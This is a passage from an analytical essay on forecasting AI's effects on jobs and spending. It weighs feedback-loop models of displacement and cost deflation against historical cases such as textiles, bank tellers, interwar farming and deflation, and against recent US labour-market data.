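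The model is also linear, so the size of a slump has no effect on how the economy works afterwards. Real slumps can do lasting damage, for instance when bankrupt firms lose their buildings, customer lists and teams. Suppose that once spending falls more than 3 units below normal, bankruptcies permanently remove another 0.3 units a quarter. The economy with a gain of 0.5 never falls that far, so its path doesn't change, but the one with a gain of 0.9 does, and it settles at −1 instead of +2. If relief had started one quarter earlier, the second economy would have bottomed out at −2.7 and recovered fully.

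With a threshold like this, delaying relief by a few months can prevent a good outcome rather than just postpone it. Forecasters rarely know where such thresholds are, which is a reason to give some probability to a lasting slump even when the most likely path ends in recovery.

Models with a fixed structure can also be too pessimistic. *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026) argues that what a system produces can change the relationships within it. New occupations are an example in the AI case. A modeller can include a rate at which new jobs appear, but can't assign a stock, wage or training time to a specific job that nobody has thought of.

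### The Limits to Growth

The best-known test of system dynamics is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote for the Club of Rome. Their computer model, World3, connects population, industrial output, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources. Two reinforcing loops drive growth, as more people have more children and factories make equipment for more factories. Balancing loops slow it as resources become more expensive to extract and pollution harms crops and health.

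Growth overshoots because the balancing loops act late. In the standard run, industrial output collapses in the first half of the twenty-first century as resources run short, and population falls later. With doubled resources, pollution causes the collapse instead. The book presented these runs as tendencies, not exact predictions.

William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, attacked the approach in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973). He was criticizing Forrester's book *World Dynamics* (1971), which contained the model that World3 grew out of. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not drawn a single relationship from data. He argued that people in Forrester's model have more children as they get richer, when the evidence shows the opposite. The model also left out technical progress and any prices that would push buyers away from scarce resources. Nordhaus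 found that its predictions changed dramatically when he changed such assumptions.

Forrester, Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had compared one relationship with data in which many things change at once. The model's link from income to births assumes that food, crowding and pollution stay the same, but in real countries they change too. They argued that when all of these vary together, the model's population growth is consistent with the data. Forrester had also long argued that leaving out a link because nobody has measured it amounts to giving it a strength of zero, which is probably the only value known to be wrong.

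Nobody has a good estimate of how many extra jobs firms automate when their sales fall by 1%, the number missing from CitriniResearch's memo. Leaving out the link from sales to automation would rule out the displacement-demand loop by assumption, as Forrester would have said. But Nordhaus was right that a result that depends on a guess is no better supported than the guess. His criticism about prices and substitution seems much stronger than Forrester's reply, and it also matters for AI, since falling prices are the core of the cost-deflation loop.

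Graham Turner, in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008), found that data for 1970–2000 matched World3's standard run much better than runs in which technology or deliberate restraint prevents collapse. Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) compared more recent data with four runs. The closest fits were the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline. In both, growth stops within about a decade of the study.

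These comparisons show that World3 described several decades of growth fairly well, perhaps better than Nordhaus's criticism would suggest. They provide much less evidence about collapse. Reinforcing loops dominated every run for most of the period, so the runs look similar, and a simple extrapolation of past growth would also have done well. The balancing loops that cause the collapse had barely begun to act, and nobody can directly observe the remaining stock of resources, which determines when the standard run turns down.

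Herrington's two best-fitting runs matched the past about equally well but ended very differently. Forecasters comparing AI scenarios with early data face the same problem, because data from before a turning point can test the loops that are already active but not the ones that are supposed to take over later.

### AI diagrams without sizes

*Seven Feedback Loops* is a white paper about AI and the economy on Futurium, a European Commission website. Futurium hosts discussion forums such as the Apply AI Alliance, and posts there are their authors' opinions, not official EU forecasts. The paper's diagram includes the displacement-demand loop and one in which business failures lead to loan defaults and less credit. Others involve social unrest, dependence on foreign AI, outdated education and the concentration of AI in a few hands. The last, "Time-Compression Crisis", describes technology moving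 faster than institutions, which isn't really a loop because nothing in it feeds back to the start.

The diagram's arrows show which variables affect which others, but not how strongly. The two runs in the worked example have the same arrows, yet one slump is nearly twice as deep as the other. The diagram also includes only loops that make a slump worse. It omits the cost-deflation loop and the balancing loops that could limit a slump, though the paper does recommend policies such as income support.

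The paper nevertheless gives probabilities: 60% for disruption that governments can manage, 25% for a faster disruption that might bring a recession of two to three years, 10% for a cascade in which several loops overwhelm institutions, and 5% for a plateau in AI progress. None of these outcomes is a boom. The paper doesn't explain where the figures come from, and a diagram that doesn't give the size of each effect can't produce them. The figures are best read as one author's judgement, and the diagram as a checklist of links to investigate. The paper says its main loop is already active because 40% of employers plan to cut staff as AI automates tasks, but that is evidence only for the loop's first link.

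Better evidence for the arrows doesn't remove this limit. *A Systems Lens on AI‑Driven Job Redesign and Early‑Career Adaptation*, a study of people starting IT careers in China, based its diagrams on published research and interviews with workers. Interviews can establish that a link exists and sometimes how people experience it, but they rarely show how strong it is across an economy.

Another Futurium paper, *Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies*, adds the idea that each loop uses up the resources that would have corrected the others. A slump that cuts tax revenue, for example, leaves a government with less money for relief. A modeller could test this by making relief shrink as spending falls.

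### The Australian simulation

Occhipinti's team, which proposed that the economy tips into a self-reinforcing slump beyond some ratio of AI to labour, has built a numerical model of Australia. *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues, 2024) uses four stocks: population, the number of people who are unemployed or want more hours, the rate at which people enter that group, and capital per unit of labour. In the moderate scenario, capital per unit of labour grows by 7% a year instead of the historical 1.8%. By mid-2050, twice as many people are unemployed or underemployed as in the baseline, disposable income per person is 26% lower, and purchasing power is 21% lower. A 2025 version in *Scientific Reports*, *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement*, gives the same main results.

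The slump in this model does not reinforce itself. More capital increases underemployment and lowers incomes, but it also raises productivity and lowers prices. These effects combine into an index of purchasing power. None of the printed equations links weak spending back to firms' sales or layoffs, so the gain of the displacement-demand loop is zero. Occhipinti and colleagues report a threshold at which purchasing power falls below the baseline. This threshold marks where the net first effect becomes negative, not where a downward spiral begins.

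Much of the result depends on their assumptions about prices. They use a hand-drawn curve on which prices fall by at most 20%, however productive the economy becomes, and apply the price cuts to only half of people's income. Cheaper goods can therefore raise purchasing power by at most about 11%. On another curve, doubling underemployment cuts average income by 20%. The model leaves out the extra profits of firms that use AI, although someone must receive them.

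The model's baseline is also doubtful. Income per person declines until 2050 even if capital keeps growing at its 1995–2023 pace, but Australians became considerably richer between 1995 and 2023. The printed equations also don't seem to match the results. With the values in the appendix, the rate at which people become underemployed can grow by at most 0.75% a year, which is far too little to double the number of underemployed people by 2050. The preprint probably contains a misprint, but a reader can't tell where.

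Occhipinti and colleagues tested their model's sensitivity by drawing 200 sets of values for four inputs, including the job creation rate and the share of income that price cuts affect. These runs gave a 95% interval of 20.6–31.8% for the fall in income. The team kept the hand-drawn curves and a five-year delay fixed, so the interval is much narrower than the real uncertainty.

Occhipinti and colleagues calculate that job creation would have to rise 10.8-fold to prevent a decline if AI took over about a quarter of current work. Their starting rate is only 0.21% of the labour force a year, so the required rate is about 2.3%. That is still demanding, but much easier to imagine than a tenfold increase.

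The model's most useful result for forecasters is that purchasing power can rise above the baseline and later fall below it. This happens when capital per unit of labour grows by 7% a year and job creation is six times its historical rate. This is one way early adoption can mislead forecasters, though the timing of the reversal depends on the same curves.

### An American model that fits the past

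*System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact*, by Moosavihaghighi, simulates the United States from 2000 to 2035 and follows the textbook method most closely of these simulations. Its model has six reinforcing loops and five balancing ones. Projected unemployment in 2035 is 5.2% if current trends continue and 6.5% if American firms invest heavily to compete with the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Both figures are well below the 10.2% in the 2028 memo.

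Part of the reason may be the sign of one link, from sales to AI spending. In the memo, firms with falling sales spend more on AI to cut costs. In Moosavihaghighi's diagram, they spend less because they have less money to invest, which turns the displacement-demand loop into a balancing loop in which weak demand slows automation. Both reactions are plausible, and firms may differ. But Moosavihaghighi and CitriniResearch both assumed the sign instead of estimating it. Evidence on what firms did with their AI budgets during a downturn would be more useful than another simulation.

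The model matches past data closely, with average errors for 2000–2024 of 2.1% for AI investment and 2.8% for the unemployment rate. But a model with many adjustable numbers can reproduce smooth trends for the wrong reasons, and this model's forecasts have already gone wrong. Its baseline has American AI investment rising from $104 billion in 2024 to $152 billion in 2035, while Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion for 2026. The two may define AI investment differently, but that is unlikely to explain why the 2026 figure is more than four times the baseline's figure for 2035.

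The policy scenarios are even weaker evidence. In one, Moosavihaghighi assumes that retraining cuts automation's effect on jobs by a third, so the model's lower unemployment follows almost directly from that assumption. In another, the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person has everything) falls to 0.37 in one table and 0.42 in another. Moosavihaghighi ran sensitivity tests but did not publish them, so readers can't see which loops the forecasts depend on.

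### Estimated and assumed speeds

Some other simulations of AI and work also let effects build up over time but don't use the system dynamics label. New Consensus is building CrashLab, a simulator that follows individual households and firms. New Consensus' *Policy Laboratory* describes a "demand spiral" that ends with 40–50% unemployment after ten years, but according to a footnote, that figure is an assumed placeholder until a simulation of a million households is ready.

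In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, firms expand when their costs fall, a part of the cost-deflation loop that the Australian model largely lacks. Unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points when AI workers cost 70% of a human wage, and by 9.2 points when they cost the same as people, because firms then fill openings with AI but save nothing that would let them grow. Cheaper AI therefore displaces fewer people in this simulation, the opposite of what most scenarios assume, though displacement depends on the price elasticity of demand.

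AI, Work and the Economy's *AI, work and the next downturn* (2026), a website by Stella Wilson with a public model, gives the clearest comparison of an assumed loop strength with an estimated one. The model simulates a stock market bust the size of the dot-com crash, with today's policies unchanged. If AI takes jobs at the pace the model assumes, 24% of the American workforce is out of work by the second quarter of 2032. The figure is 16% at the fastest pace that the trend in jobs data allows, and 18% at the pace measured up to the latest months. Using a pace estimated from data instead of the assumed one therefore lowers predicted joblessness by a quarter to a third.

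The other important number in the model is the share of jobs cut in a downturn that firms then automate. When Wilson doubles it, about 46% of the workforce is out of work by mid-2032 and the figure is still rising. Nobody has been able to measure that share under current conditions, because no large downturn has happened since AI agents became capable of professional work. Forecasters using the model should test a wide range of values for the share and report how the results change.

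## What past technological transitions show

Earlier machines cut the labour needed to make cloth, steel and food and to run a bank, and economic historians have reconstructed what happened to output, prices and jobs. Their evidence is most useful for estimating two things that modellers usually have to assume: how much more people buy when a product gets cheaper, and what displaced workers do next.

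### Cotton, steel and cars

American mills adopted the power loom from 1814, and output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold over the nineteenth century. Mills still hired more workers because consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, found the same pattern in steel after the Bessemer process arrived in 1856 and in cars after Henry Ford's assembly line of 1913. In each industry, jobs grew alongside productivity for decades, then shrank while productivity kept growing.

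In VoxEU's *Automation and jobs*, Bessen says he thinks demand for cloth was eventually mostly met. In the early 1800s the average adult had one set of clothes, so cheaper cloth met a large pent-up demand. By the mid-twentieth century most people had full closets, and as prices kept falling they bought only a little more, for things like draperies and upholstery.

Suppose each worker makes *A* yards of cloth and competition makes the price fall in step with *A*. Employment is the quantity people buy divided by *A*. When productivity rises by 1%, jobs therefore change by about (ε − 1)%, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Automation adds jobs if ε is above 1 and removes them if it is below 1. Bessen's estimates for the three industries start far above 1 and end close to zero:

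| Industry | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end | Change in jobs for each 1% rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | +1.1%, later −1.0% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | +2.5%, later −0.8% |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | +5.8%, later −0.9% |

Between 1950 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from 350,000 to 16,000 in textiles and from 550,000 to 100,000 in steel. Bessen attributes 71% of the textile losses and 80% of the steel losses to productivity gains that demand no longer matched. After 1995, these gains explain only about a third of the textile losses, and competition from clothing made abroad explains most of the rest.

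Bessen fitted each curve to an industry's whole history, so the close fit doesn't mean that anyone in 1900 could have predicted when demand would level off. Sales also grew because of population growth, not just lower prices. His employment estimates multiply demand per person by population, and the American population grew about fourteenfold between 1800 and 1900. Few countries adopting AI today can expect population growth to add much to demand.

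The change in demand could also come much faster with AI. Cotton cloth took two centuries to become about a thousand times cheaper after inflation. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen that far in a few years. The price of finished work, such as a tax return, falls much more slowly than the price of the tokens used to produce it. Still, an industry could plausibly go from unmet demand to saturation within one person's career, which would leave workers less time to retire or retrain.

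New technology should harm service jobs less than manufacturing jobs if demand for services is less saturated than demand for goods. Bessen tested this with computers, using American data for 1984–2007. Computer use was associated with job losses of about 3% a year in manufacturing and with job growth about 1% a year faster in other industries. But when he controlled for lasting differences between industries, the association was negative in both groups, though still worse in manufacturing. These results are fairly good evidence that manufacturing was more exposed, but weak evidence that computers created jobs in other industries.

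The cotton and steel industries were too small to test the displacement-demand loop. Textiles lost about 5,500 production jobs a year between 1950 and 2011, and the lost pay could hardly have reduced total spending in an economy with tens of millions of workers. Forecasters can use the cotton and steel figures to estimate the net first effect of automation, but not the loop gain.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

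Chemical Bank installed the first American cash machine on Long Island in 1969, and the country had about 400,000 by 2015, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). A transaction cost a bank 27 cents by machine and $1.07 with a teller. Yet the number of tellers held steady or rose for decades. Bessen (2015), in *Tellers, toil and technology*, explains that the machines cut the average urban branch from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling financial services.

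The growth in branches didn't quite offset the fall in tellers per branch. If 100 branches with 20 tellers each become 143 branches with 13 each, the number of tellers falls from 2,000 to 1,859, or 7%. Some of the new branches also had nothing to do with the machines, because many states were relaxing their limits on branches at the time, as Conversable Economist notes. So even during the good years, cheaper branches alone probably didn't create enough work to replace what the machines took over.

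People who tell this story usually stop before about 2010. The count for 1970 below comes from the Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*. The others are official figures from more than one series, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, so small differences mean little.

| Year | Tellers in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Just under 300,000 |
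| 2007 | 607,960 |
| 2010 | 560,000 |
| 2020 | 423,570 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 |

Bank teller jobs roughly doubled in 37 years and then fell by 44% in 18. In *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, Oks (2026) attributes the fall to mobile banking. Cash machines took over some of the work inside a branch, but customers who bank by phone hardly need a branch. The number of US branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000 (Richmond Fed, 2025). Oks notes that most of the decline happened in wealthier areas, which were more likely to adopt digital banking early. That supports his explanation, though bank mergers and years of low interest rates may also have led banks to close some branches.

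Government forecasters underestimated how much online and mobile banking would reduce demand for bank tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cited both as a reason for weaker demand in the 2012 edition of its *Tellers* page, but still projected 567,300 tellers in 2020. Its May 2020 count was a quarter lower.

In August 2026, Schickling described AI and jobs in *Vanguard Chief Economist* as "still in an ATM phase". That may be accurate, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because thirty years of stable employment alongside ATMs did not protect bank tellers from the next technology. AI could plausibly help people in existing workplaces at first and later make some of those workplaces unnecessary.

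### British wages during industrialisation

Output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) gives these figures, which Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause* (2019) quotes. Paul Kedrosky offered this period, which Allen named after Friedrich Engels, as a parallel to the 2028 memo. If output and wages had been measured with the same price index, a labour share of 60% would have fallen to about 46%. That is a larger fall than the memo's, but over 60 years instead of four.

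In Allen's account, mechanisation raised the return on capital, and owners invested much of their extra profit in more mills and machines. This investment kept total spending up while wages stagnated, but two generations of workers received little of the gain. After about 1840, the larger stock of capital helped wages grow in line with output again.

Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, doubts that machines did this. He compares wages with the price of what workers make and, separately, with the price of what they buy. A weaver's wage might keep pace with the price of cloth but fall behind the prices of bread and rent. Crafts finds that wages measured against the price of output grew about as fast as productivity, so the labour share changed little. He also finds technical progress was modest, and tells economists who want an example of labour-saving technology badly hurting labour's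 share to "look elsewhere".

If Crafts is right, Britain is a poor precedent for the memo's collapsing labour share, but it would still illustrate a weakness in the cost-deflation loop. Cheaper cloth did little for families who spent most of their money on food, and cheaper legal advice or software would do little for families who spend most of theirs on housing. Forecasters who expect AI to raise real incomes should check how much of an ordinary household's budget goes on things AI makes cheaper.

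### American farming between the wars

American farming in the 1920s and 1930s is the strongest precedent for the displacement-demand loop, because farms employed more than a quarter of American workers in 1920. A slump in farm incomes could therefore reduce spending nationwide. The number of tractors grew from about 250,000 to over 900,000 during the 1920s, which freed land that had grown feed for horses.

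*Mobility Constraints, Productivity Trends, and Extended Crises*, by Delli Gatti, Gallegati, Joseph Stiglitz and colleagues, argues that rising farm productivity helped cause the Great Depression. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so extra output lowered farmers' total income. Many farmers then couldn't afford to move to a city and start again in manufacturing. Because they stayed, farm wages fell and output rose further. Poorer farm families bought fewer manufactured goods, and the slump spread to the factories.

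When demand is inelastic, a small rise in output can greatly reduce producers' revenue. If the price elasticity of food is 0.2, selling 10% more food takes a price cut of about 38%, and farmers' total revenue falls by about 32%. The economist Gardiner Means calculated in 1935 that actual farm prices had fallen by 63% since 1929, while farm output had fallen by only 6%. Over the same period, makers of farm machinery had cut their prices by 6% and their output by 80%. Meanwhile the farm population grew by almost 2 million between 1930 and 1933, as people who couldn't find city jobs stayed on the land or went back to it.

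Means's figures fit the argument, but they also show that farm output barely changed in those years, so a burst of productivity can't explain why prices collapsed after 1929. By most measures, American farm productivity grew slowly until the late 1930s and much faster afterwards. A general collapse in spending explains the timing better. Banks failed in waves, and the money supply fell by about a third between 1929 and 1933. On this reading, the depression was more a cause of farmers' ruin than a result of it.

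Every dollar farmers lost through lower prices was a dollar somebody else saved on food, the same point Barro made about the delivery fees in the memo. Total demand falls only if farmers cut their spending by more than food buyers raise theirs. That may have happened, because American farm mortgage debt had roughly tripled between 1910 and the early 1920s. Farmers with fixed payments had to cut their other spending, which is the exception Krugman allows in his criticism of the memo.

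The best evidence against blaming the Depression on farm productivity alone comes from after World War II. American farms employed about 11 million people in 1940 and 4.5 million in 1970, a much faster decline than in the 1920s, yet the economy boomed. Stiglitz has replied that wartime spending solved the problem by moving people to cities and training them for factory work. That is reasonable, but it implies that the effect of the same technology depends on whether total spending is strong enough to create jobs elsewhere.

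Delli Gatti and colleagues also apply their argument to manufacturing before the 2008 financial crisis, where the housing and banking collapse is again a competing explanation. When workers can't move out of a large sector with heavy debts and inelastic demand, a slump can be deeper and longer. Their work supports this claim better than the claim that these conditions start the slump. At least one of these conditions may apply to AI, since Korinek and colleagues expect laid-off cognitive workers to have trouble finding other kinds of work.

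### Falling prices in good times and bad

The cost-deflation loop depends on falling prices, which many people associate with the 1930s. Prices also fell from 1873 to 1896, when railways, steamships, cheap steel and new farmland lowered the cost of goods and the gold standard limited the supply of money. American prices fell roughly 2% a year while real output grew 3–4%. Some economists, including Bordo and Filardo (2004) in *Deflation in a historical perspective*, call deflation of this kind "good". But the period also included severe slumps in the 1870s and 1890s, and farmers with mortgages protested bitterly.

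In his 1933 theory of debt-deflation, the economist Irving Fisher explained why falling prices can be ruinous when people and firms owe too much. They sell assets to repay their loans, which shrinks bank deposits and the money supply. Prices fall, so the remaining debts are harder to repay, and more firms go bankrupt. The surviving firms cut output and jobs, frightened people hoard money, and prices fall again. Fisher summed up the loop as "the more the debtors pay, the more they owe". He estimated that by early 1933 Americans had reduced their debts by about 20% while the buying power of a dollar had risen by 75%, so they owed about 40% more in real terms than when they started paying (0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4).

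How fast prices fall matters a lot in this theory. If prices fall by 2% a year, as they did in the late nineteenth century, the sum borrowed on a ten-year loan buys about 22% more goods when it is repaid than when it was lent. American consumer prices fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, which raised the real value of a fixed debt by a third in four years. Borrowers and lenders can also allow for a slow, steady fall when they agree on an interest rate, but few can plan for a sudden one.

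Later economists tested whether falling prices usually accompany depression. Kehoe and Atkeson (2004), in *Deflation and Depression*, compared inflation with output growth in 17 countries over more than 100 years and found virtually no link outside the 1930s. Benhabib (2006), in *Moderate Inflation and the Deflation-Depression Link*, objects that fitting a single straight line to the data hides the pattern. Growth tends to rise as inflation goes from negative to moderate, but it is slow when inflation is very high. Deflation could therefore be worse for growth than mild inflation without causing depressions.

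The largest of these studies, *The costs of deflations* (2015), comes from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. It covers up to 38 economies over 140 years and again finds only a weak link between deflation and growth, which comes mostly from the Great Depression. World Economic Forum (2015) reports that in the interwar period, growth was 3.6 percentage points lower in the five years after prices peaked than in the five years before. Growth was 0.6 points lower under the classical gold standard before 1914 and 0.3 points higher after 1945, but these two differences were not statistically significant.

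The same study also tested Fisher's argument and found no sign that high debt had made falling consumer prices more harmful. Falling property prices did far more damage, especially when private debt was high. These results suggest that forecasters should worry less about cheaper goods and more about the memo's last link, from lost salaries to mortgages and house prices. They don't refute Fisher's account of the 1930s, since one catastrophe carries little weight among 140 years of mostly mild deflations.

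An average over many past deflations also mixes price falls caused by better technology with those caused by weak spending. AI could cause both at once, so forecasters can't tell from falling prices alone which loop is stronger. They also need to look at output and employment.

### What forecasters expected at the time

Some of the best-known forecasts of how automation would affect work are now old enough to check. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes looked a century ahead. In 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal warned President Johnson about computers and automatic machinery in a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. A commission that Congress had set up to study automation published its report in 1966. In the 1980s Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, and his colleague Faye Duchin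 projected the effects of computers. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated which American occupations computers could take over.

| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930 | Living standards four to eight times higher by 2030, and a 15-hour working week | Incomes in Britain and the United States are already within his range, but full-time workers still work more than twice 15 hours |
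| *The Triple Revolution*, 1964 | Almost unlimited output that needs fewer and fewer workers | US unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969 |
| US commission, 1966 | Automation would not cause mass unemployment in the next decade if total demand kept growing | Employment kept growing, but unemployment reached 8.5% in 1975 |
| Leontief and Duchin, 1980s | By 2000, the same output would need over 20 million fewer workers | US employment rose from 99 million in 1980 to 137 million in 2000 |
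| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two | US employment rose from about 145 million in 2012 to 170 million in 2024 |

Keynes was right about productivity, but people chose to consume more instead of working much less, as Flight pointed out in his reply to the memo, and this kept demand for labour high. Keynes also thought that technological unemployment would be temporary, and that it arose because people found ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it.

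*The Triple Revolution* overestimated how quickly machines would replace people, the first link in the displacement loop. Its signatories thought the connection between jobs and incomes was already breaking and proposed a guaranteed income for everyone, but American productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s. They also underestimated demand, which a large tax cut in 1964 and spending on the Vietnam War soon raised.

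The 1966 commission came closest to being right. It argued that technology "eliminates jobs, not work" and that unemployment depended mainly on whether total spending kept up with productivity. But it was too confident that governments could keep demand strong. In the 1970s, governments faced high inflation and high unemployment together, and fighting one made the other worse. Unemployment peaked while productivity growth was slowing, the opposite of what people who feared automation had expected.

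Leontief and Duchin calculated how much labour computers would save if the economy produced a fixed list of goods. This assumes that demand does not respond to falling costs, so it leaves out the cost-deflation loop. Their projection was a reasonable measure of the jobs technology could displace, but many readers took it as a forecast of unemployment, and as a forecast it was bound to be too gloomy. Leontief encouraged that reading when he compared workers to horses, whose role in farming shrank and then disappeared after tractors arrived.

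Frey and Osborne estimated which occupations computers could technically take over, not how many jobs firms would actually automate. Many readers skipped the steps from technical feasibility to adoption and from adoption to layoffs. Frey and Osborne gave tellers a 98% chance of being automatable and accountants 94%, but teller jobs have since fallen by over a third while accounting jobs have grown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) projects that total employment will grow by another 5.2 million by 2034.

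Most of these forecasts overestimated job losses, but that is only modest evidence that today's warnings are wrong too. People remember failed alarming predictions better than failed reassuring ones, such as the official projection for bank tellers. Forecasters can learn more from the errors by examining each step in the causal chain separately. Past forecasters were mostly better at predicting what machines could do than how fast firms would use them, and they were worst at predicting what people would buy with the savings.

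### Too few cases, and machines that may take the new jobs

Perhaps three past transitions were large enough to show how technology can affect a whole economy: British industrialisation, American farming, and the spread of computers since the 1980s. The changes in cotton, steel, cars and bank telling were each too small to cause a national slump. Whether any of the three larger transitions contributed to a depression depends on how one interprets the 1930s.

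Laplace's rule of succession turns such counts into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next one at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If none of the three transitions helped cause a depression, the chance for the next one is 1 in 5. If only the farming transition did, it is 2 in 5. These figures are probably too high, because with so little data they mostly reflect the rule's starting assumption that every probability is equally likely. But a forecaster who concludes that the chance is close to zero because technology has never caused a slump is claiming far more than three cases can support.

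AI may also differ from earlier machines in the most important respect, its ability to do newly created work. The loom could weave but couldn't do the jobs that a richer country later created in offices, hospitals and schools. Workers moved into those jobs because people were better than machines at most of them. If AI can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, firms could give it many of the new jobs.

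Bessen's formula shows why it matters whether AI does most of the work or all of it. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a service, the price falls tenfold, and the price elasticity of demand stays at 1.2. People then buy almost 16 times as much, and since each unit takes a tenth of the labour, employment rises by 58%. If AI does all of the work, employment is zero however much people buy. The formula assumes that technology makes workers more productive without replacing them completely. Bessen argues that complete replacement has been rare, which was true of the technologies he studied.

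Leontief's horses are the usual example of complete replacement. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and 3 million by 1960, because once engines could pull things, there was little other work for horses to do. People can do many more kinds of work, own shares in the machines, and vote for governments that tax the machines, and these differences protect their incomes more than their jobs.

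Oks gives the best argument that the jobs will last too. He writes that employment depends on whether people and AI working together still produce more than AI alone, and that workplaces are full of bottlenecks that only people can currently clear. But he expects this advantage to disappear faster than it did with earlier technologies, and his account of the bank tellers describes how that can happen. Mobile banking removed the branch and, with it, most of the bottlenecks. The earlier cases can't show how long people will keep an advantage in new kinds of work, because no earlier machine competed with people for that work.

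## What current data say about each loop

The American economy in late 2026 doesn't yet resemble either of the two 2028 scenarios. GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter and unemployment is steady at around 4%, according to *Oxford Economics sees 'deep and painful' recession ahead for the US economy* (Pringle, 2026). Economy-wide figures like these could hide a loop that has only just started, so forecasters need to check each link in a loop separately.

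### How much work people do with AI

Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1–6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and they reported saving 1.4–2.2% of their hours. Meng and Chen take both figures from the Real-Time Population Survey, which Flight also cited in his reply to the memo. Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario has people doing 4% of their work with AI by 2030. Employed Americans have already reached that level by the survey's measure, although the survey and the scenario define the share differently.

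About 160 million Americans have jobs. If employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, they would have cut 2.2 to 3.5 million jobs. But the survey counts only the hours in which a person uses AI, so it misses work that AI does alone, such as answering customers' questions overnight. Such work is probably growing as AI agents improve, and nobody has a good measure of it.

### Jobs in exposed occupations

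The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks how the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. Their first report, covering 33 months, found a broadly stable labour market. Their analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

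White-collar job figures look worse. The United States has lost about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports these numbers from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which put white-collar employment 1.5 million, or about 4.5%, below its 2005–19 trend. The researchers add that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain some of the shortfall. Its size also depends on the trend line, and white-collar employment might not have kept growing at its old pace even without AI.

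Most of the missing workers were never hired, so they don't appear in layoff statistics. In a Cleveland Fed commentary, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations are not losing jobs any faster than before, but they take longer to find new ones.

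Surveys of workers also miss graduates whose first job was never advertised, since they would probably answer no when asked whether they had lost a job to AI. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports an August 2026 YouGov poll of 1,250 American workers, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6% said they had gotten a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. The 3% amounts to fewer than 40 people, so the true share could easily be 2% or 4%.

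### What the null results rule out

A null result, in which a study finds no clear effect, may mean that nothing happened or that the study was too imprecise to detect it. Meng and Chen re-estimated two comparisons of more and less exposed occupations, one from the Budget Lab and one by the economist Bharat Chandar, to try to determine which explanation fits. They used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate.

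They began with a benchmark. Workers save about 0.36 hours for each hour they spend using AI. If employers turned all of that into job cuts, an occupation that did 10% of its work with AI would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. Meng and Chen write the change in an occupation's employment *L* as

Δ log *L* = −*qDu*

where *u* measures how much of the occupation's work people already do with AI, *D* converts that measure into a share of working time, and *q* is the job loss per unit of AI time. Full conversion of saved time into job cuts therefore means *q* = 0.36.

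Next they asked which values of *q* fit the employment data. In the Budget Lab comparison, which runs from early 2022 to early 2026, employment in exposed occupations grew 1.3% more than elsewhere, with a 95% confidence interval from a relative fall of 5.0% to a relative rise of 7.6%. A 5.0% fall corresponds to a *q* of 0.39, just above the benchmark. Full conversion would have caused a relative fall of about 4.6%, which is within the interval, so the data do not rule it out. Chandar's comparison gives an upper bound of 0.45 for *q*, against a benchmark of 0.35.

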